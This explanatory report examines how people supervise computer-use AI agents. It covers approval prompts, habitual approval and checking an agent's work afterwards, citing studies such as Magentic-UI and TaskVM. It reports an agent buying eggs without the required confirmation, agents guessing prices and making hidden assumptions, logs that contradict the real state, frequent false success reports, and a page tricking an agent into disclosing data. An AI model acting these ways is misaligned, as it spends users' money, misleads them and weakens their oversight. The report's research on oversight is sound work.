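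The experiment also left out the main drawback of asking, because a simulated user is always present and replies at once. GAIA's questions have factual answers, so answering them wrongly has no irreversible consequences. The results are good evidence that a little help can greatly improve an agent's performance, but weak evidence about how often it should interrupt a busy person. The researchers also studied Magentic-UI with real users.

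### Approval by habit

A confirmation protects the user only if the user reads it. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post on Claude Code's auto mode that users approved 93 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a long run of reasonable requests can make users complacent, just as a machine that usually works can.

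Older software shows the same problem. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the permission lists that Android phones displayed before users installed an application. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the lists, and only 3 percent of those surveyed online answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Per-application permission for an agent is harder to understand, because it covers whatever the agent may later decide to do in that application.

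People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past 70 percent of the warnings about faulty encryption, which often appeared on harmless sites, but past fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. So a warning that appears rarely and usually signals a real danger can still work.

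This is an argument for prompting less often, and only for actions that matter. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use of Claude Code, because the agent could work freely within set limits and had to ask only before going beyond them. Tech Brew's reviewer found Cowork's constant requests cumbersome and would presumably have welcomed fewer. Reducing prompts is harder when an agent works in the user's own applications, where Anthropic has no such sandbox.

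Grouping questions can make users more likely to approve requests without checking them. A user who comes back to five agents and twenty pending approvals is likely to clear the list quickly, and a "Confirm all" button makes that easier. It helps if each request includes the details needed to judge it. A list of names and dates, unlike "Submit 12 registrations?", gives the user a chance to notice that one visitor is coming in the wrong month.

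Approving a plan can give false confidence in another way, because the agent may not follow it. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had done the work as described.

### Agents that don't ask

If an agent fails to ask before it acts, the user has no chance to refuse. In February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's launch, the Washington Post's technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described such a case in *I let ChatGPT's new "agent" manage my life*. He had asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including delivery charges, without asking him first. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. The company acknowledged the failure and said it would improve the safeguard.

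In tests that OpenAI published when it launched Operator, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent making ten purchases would have a 57 percent chance of skipping at least one confirmation, assuming each purchase is independent. Newer models may do better, but any safeguard that depends on the model recognising when to ask can fail this way.

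Some limits don't depend on the model's judgement. Operator could complete the order only because its browser had access to an account that could pay. Without a saved card, it would have had to stop at the checkout and ask for one. Blocklists, bank spending limits, and accounts that can prepare a payment but not release it work the same way. These limits are less precise than a well-chosen question, and they will sometimes block an action the user wanted and leave the agent waiting.

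## Can checking the result afterwards replace watching?

A user who leaves an agent to work can check its result and trace afterwards. This is more convenient than live supervision because the user can choose when to check and doesn't have to keep pace with the agent. But the user has to notice any errors while there is still time to fix them. In one experiment, people missed almost half of an agent's wrong answers even though checking was their only task.

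### Leaving three tasks and coming back

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how well people review the work of Magentic-UI. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research, which built the prototype, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

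In the multitasking experiment, each participant ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again, so the results measure the person and the agent working together.

| Task | Wrong results | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the section it needed |
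| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the price of a youth ticket |

The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers also graded generously. Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but they did not count a list as wrong if the agent had reached a reasonable answer in an unexpected way.

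Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review the work later, largely because the agent was slow. But reviewing the work later was tedious, and nine complained that the text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. One said that if they missed the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back".

Most of the aquarium errors came from assumptions the agent made along the way. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the people affected noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Someone who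 read only the final figure would have had little reason to suspect that assumption.

That participant shows what a user gives up by leaving, but also how unreliable watching is, since the others had the same live view and missed the same assumption. Even so, the agent failed to produce the resident prices that the two then asked for.

Participants differed in how closely they checked the agent's work. Four focused on the final result, and four checked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but chose not to investigate. One of these three noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

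Some departures from the instructions did not bother the user. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed, and thought five was probably enough. The three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, using the average, the highest or the weekend price. A reviewer other than the user could not have known which calculation was right.

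### Three ways to summarise the record

If a full trace is too long to read, a summary might help. In their next experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three kinds of summary and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the multitasking experiment. They asked participants to imagine returning to the agent's finished answer to a question they had set, and to decide whether it was correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

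The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification was mostly about the outcome. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick against each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership would not include guests. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

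| Summary | Wrong answers people spotted | Right answers people accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. The error percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst designs differ by six answers. Each design also had its own set of questions, and some sets may have been harder than others. The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation.

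People may also have done better with the specification because it was harder to use, which may have made them look more closely at what the agent had done. They turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary, and one person called the specification's context "very torn apart".

The researchers wrote all three summaries by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick. Any real system that builds its summary from the agent's record would repeat the same mistakes.

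### Faster checking and more confidence

For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues turned the specification into a fuller interface, where selecting a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching line of the trace and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, so the reader could distinguish information the agent had failed to find from information that contradicted the answer.

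Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, a standard way of expressing how large an effect is:

*Hedges' g ≈ (average with the new interface − average with the old one) ÷ typical spread of individual results*

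The full calculation also shrinks the effect size slightly to correct for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means that the new interface lowered the measurement, which is an improvement if the measurement is time.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
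| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who found an error did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the new interface, though individual times typically differed from the average by about 60 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about 74 of every 100 people who found an error with the new interface would be quicker than the average for the old one. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 57, close to the 50 that would mean no difference. For confidence in a wrong judgement, it is about 80.

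The confidence intervals are wide because the experiment was small. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, so there may be no time saving. The interval for misplaced confidence narrowly excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. Participants who missed an error were also more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new interface.

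The earlier example of a 12-minute task assumed that the user's check catches every failure. If the agent fails 30 percent of the time and the user misses 11 failures in 24, about 14 tasks in every 100 end with a wrong result that the user accepts as correct. The user's average time also falls, from 10.6 minutes to about 9, because the user doesn't redo those tasks. An employer who measured only time would conclude that the agent had become more useful.

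### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the summary experiment, six people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that it looked "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar process.

A summary of the agent's process can reveal a missing or foolish step but hardly ever a badly executed one, because it leaves out the details that would show the mistake in order to stay short. For example, a flowchart of a visitor's registration has the same boxes for the wrong month as for the right one. This probably explains why the flowchart, the summary most concerned with process, did worst on wrong answers.

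Evidence can mislead in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots seemed to support it. A highlighted price shows that the agent saw that price, but not whether there was a cheaper one on a page it never opened. In the recipe task, the missing dishes were further down a page where the agent had stopped scrolling. One participant in the final experiment said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

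People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the same experiment, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations and four compared screenshots with the text, and some then missed an error elsewhere. A sum can be correct even if the agent started with the wrong ticket price. The researchers suspect that the green ticks added to the false confidence, since a column of them is the first thing a reader sees.

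Hiding the agent's process is not a solution, because participants also used it to catch errors. One realised that the agent had never read the review it was supposed to judge. Others felt lost when the specification listed requirements without the order of events. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a good display should start from the outcome and make the details easy to reach. The display they built does this, but it did not help people catch more errors.

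The experiments may overstate or understate how well people review agents' work in practice. Employees of a technology firm probably understand an agent's trace better than most office workers would, and many redid the task in a browser during the final experiment, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. But they had not set the questions themselves, and people checking their own shopping or travel know better what they want. The questions were also about finding information, so none of the 12 people in the final experiment had to check whether an agent had sent, bought or deleted the right thing. None of them watched the runs live either, so the results don't show whether watching would have worked better.

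### Showing less of the record

Most steps in an agent's trace don help a person check the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 traces of agents working on websites and marked the steps needed to verify the answer. The average trace had about 12 steps, and only three of them were needed. The rest were loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Their tool uses a language model to pick out the pages behind the answer and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position restored. In one of their examples, an agent was asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page and change it there, with the student filter and price sorting still in place.

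Fourteen people at a university used the tool and an ordinary chat interface with source links to check eight answers, half of them wrong. When they reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 with the chat interface. They got 46 of 56 answers right with the tool and 42 of 56 with the chat interface, a difference small enough to be chance. Here too, the clear gain was in speed. The tool found only 86 percent of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and an error on one of the missing pages would be easy to overlook.

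Studies often find that clearer displays help people read an agent's trace faster. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done. With a clearer display of the trace, they answered 38 percent faster and got 93 percent right instead of 80. But the questions told them what to look for and where it was, while someone who returns to a finished task doesn't know whether there is an error or where it might be.

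Checking a result gets harder as runs get longer. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research tasks, some lasting more than 19 hours. Most said they needed an hour or two, or longer, to make sense of a finished run. Asking the agent to explain itself helps only if they already know which decision to ask about. In one illustration, an agent narrows six families of AI models to two and adopts a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. Both choices affect the findings, but a reader has no particular reason to ask about either.

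Suh and colleagues built a display that draws the agent's run as a tree, including the options the agent set aside. Fourteen people who tried it reported understanding the agent's decisions better, with less effort. These reports need some caution, because people in the Magentic-UI experiment felt surer of their judgements without judging better. The agents in Suh's study were doing research rather than operating a screen, but a long office task raises the same problem of understanding the agent's decisions.

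Expert review of long records is expensive, as *AgentHorizon* (2026) points out, so researchers are also building software checkers that judge an agent by its screenshots or the machine's data instead of the agent's claims. *VeriCUA* (2026) and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describe examples.

### Reviewing as a weekly job

A laboratory session lasts an hour, but someone who uses agents every day has to keep checking them for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant that had helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Alongside their teaching, the tutors had to read anonymous chat logs, rather than a screen agent's actions, after the fact and comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five conversations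 a week. They could skip most of the 2,493 interactions, which nobody could have followed live.

The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work boring and repetitive. One called it tiring, and another eventually did not want to read any more. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers changed the assistant's instructions only once in response to the comments.

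In week nine, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with one another, receive comments on their own reviews and message students. Tutors liked the sharing page and the filter best, the filter because it let them choose what to read. They still had doubts about whether the work mattered.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One realised they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone first has to decide how the assistant should behave.

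The study had eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it did not measure how many bad answers they caught. Some of the problems it found would be milder for an employee checking visitor registrations, who has a clear standard in the list of visitors and can see the effect of correcting a date. The work would be about as repetitive, however. The employee would have more to read than someone watching a reliable agent, who struggles to stay alert because so little happens, but most of the records would be alike.

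### What the user can still undo

Whether finding a mistake afterwards helps the user depends on what the agent did. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three kinds. Reversible actions, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leave no effect once the user undoes them. Compensatable actions have an effect outside the computer that a second action can partly make up for. For example, a mistaken announcement can be followed by a cancellation. Irreversible actions, such as deleting an account's archive or completing a payment, have no remedy within the software.

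Everyday tasks don't always fit neatly into one kind, because the remedy may depend on other people.

| What the agent did | What the user can do on finding it later | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in a draft or an unsent form | Change it back | Nothing |
| Edited or deleted a file | Restore an earlier version, if one still exists | Copies that others have already opened |
| Entered the wrong date in a calendar or booking system | Correct the entry | People who have acted on the wrong date |
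| Sent a message to the wrong person | Send a correction or apology | The recipient has read it |
| Made a payment | Ask the seller or bank for a refund | Fees, delay, or the whole loss if they refuse |
| Disclosed personal data | Change a leaked password, or ask the recipient to delete the data | Whoever received it may keep or pass on a copy |

The same click can be harmless or serious, depending on what it sends. If an agent emails a colleague the wrong meeting time, a second email can mostly fix the mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sent the salary list. Disclosure is also harder to discover than other harms. A payment will appear on a bank statement, but data that a malicious page tricked the agent into entering may look like an ordinary completed form in the trace.

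Many of an agent's mistakes, including most of the errors OpenAI found before launching Operator, are mild enough to review afterwards. A review could not have stopped Operator from buying eggs for the Washington Post columnist, but it might have helped him ask for a refund.

Many mistakes can also be fixed only for a limited time. A hotel may allow free cancellation until six in the evening, and Gemini soon deletes its backups on a Mac. A user who checks the twelve registrations the same afternoon can correct a wrong month weeks before anyone arrives, but if the system sends each visitor an automatic invitation, some may have booked a train by that afternoon. How soon the user needs to check depends on the action, and an agent that reports only that a task is complete doesn't tell them how long they have.

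Finding a mistake late also leaves more to repair. A user who sees a wrong assumption after five minutes can stop the agent, but one who finds it after an hour may have to discard 55 minutes of work built on it. Four participants in the multitasking experiment wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue. Software could allow this if the steps since then had only changed files or drafts, but not if the agent had already sent the results to a client.

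Checking afterwards can replace watching for a task whose steps are all reversible, as long as the user checks in time and notices any errors. For a payment, a confidential message or a release of personal data, the user has to judge the action before it happens, either by watching the agent or by approving the action.

### Checking the outcome instead of the steps

Yang and colleagues built a prototype, TaskVM, that tries to make an agent's work easier to verify and to recover from. It asks the user to judge the state of the applications instead of the agent's steps. Suppose a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team should change, and a flight booking should stay as it is. TaskVM lists these facts beside the live applications, with the value the user wants, the values the agent must leave alone, and the value currently on the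 screen. The task counts as complete only under this condition:

*complete = the screen shows every value the user wanted, and every protected value is unchanged*

A separate model call, not the working agent, decides whether the condition holds. It inspects new screenshots and cannot see the agent's reasoning, so the agent gets no credit for a plausible process. A side effect on a protected record counts as a failure. This check would have helped in the pizza task, where the log and the cart showed different numbers of added items.

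On 36 tasks in simulated applications, TaskVM met every condition in 21. An agent using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without this structure did so in 18, and one that wrote a plan first did so in 17. This lead is small, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the plain agent, averaging about 9 minutes per task compared with about 4. A user who is away from the computer may not mind the wait, and false reports of success are common enough (about half of ParaGUI's were false) that an independent check seems worth some delay.

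The difference was clearer in recovery. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it, while the two other agents, which had no restore function, did so in none of eight. When a user asks to go back, TaskVM works out the reverse actions from its record of what the agent did and carries them out on the screen. Before it starts, it shows which steps it can undo and locks the rest, with a label explaining why. In further tests with harder tasks, it failed only one of 18 variants, and that failure was also in a rollback.

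The check can miss errors. The same model plays every role, so the checker may misread a screen in the same way as the agent. The checker also sees only what the applications display, and an airline's page may show the new date even though the refund has failed. Finally, the user has to say in advance what must not change, which takes effort and foresight. Someone who asked for aquarium prices without thinking about residency would not list it as a condition.

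Yang and colleagues also compared TaskVM with an ordinary chat interface in a study of 37 people, mostly students and researchers. They played back recorded runs with prepared errors to keep the agent's behaviour the same for both. Participants rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat, and their control over recovery at 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with the chat. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback function, while two reset something through the chat.

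But they were no better at fixing the problem. With each interface, participants had corrected it by the end of the trial in 18 of the 35 scored cases. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the recordings favoured neither interface, which is reasonable, since they designed the experiment to study perception. But the added trust therefore came without evidence that users had become more effective, as did the extra confidence in the Magentic-UI experiment.

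TaskVM may have improved people's judgement of how well they understood the state of the applications. When asked about it, people using the chat interface were 71 percent confident on average but got everything right only 45 percent of the time. With TaskVM, confidence was 70 percent and accuracy 57 percent, which halves the gap between the two. The researchers do not claim that the improvement is real, because they had only about 20 sets of answers for each interface and only eight people answered under both.
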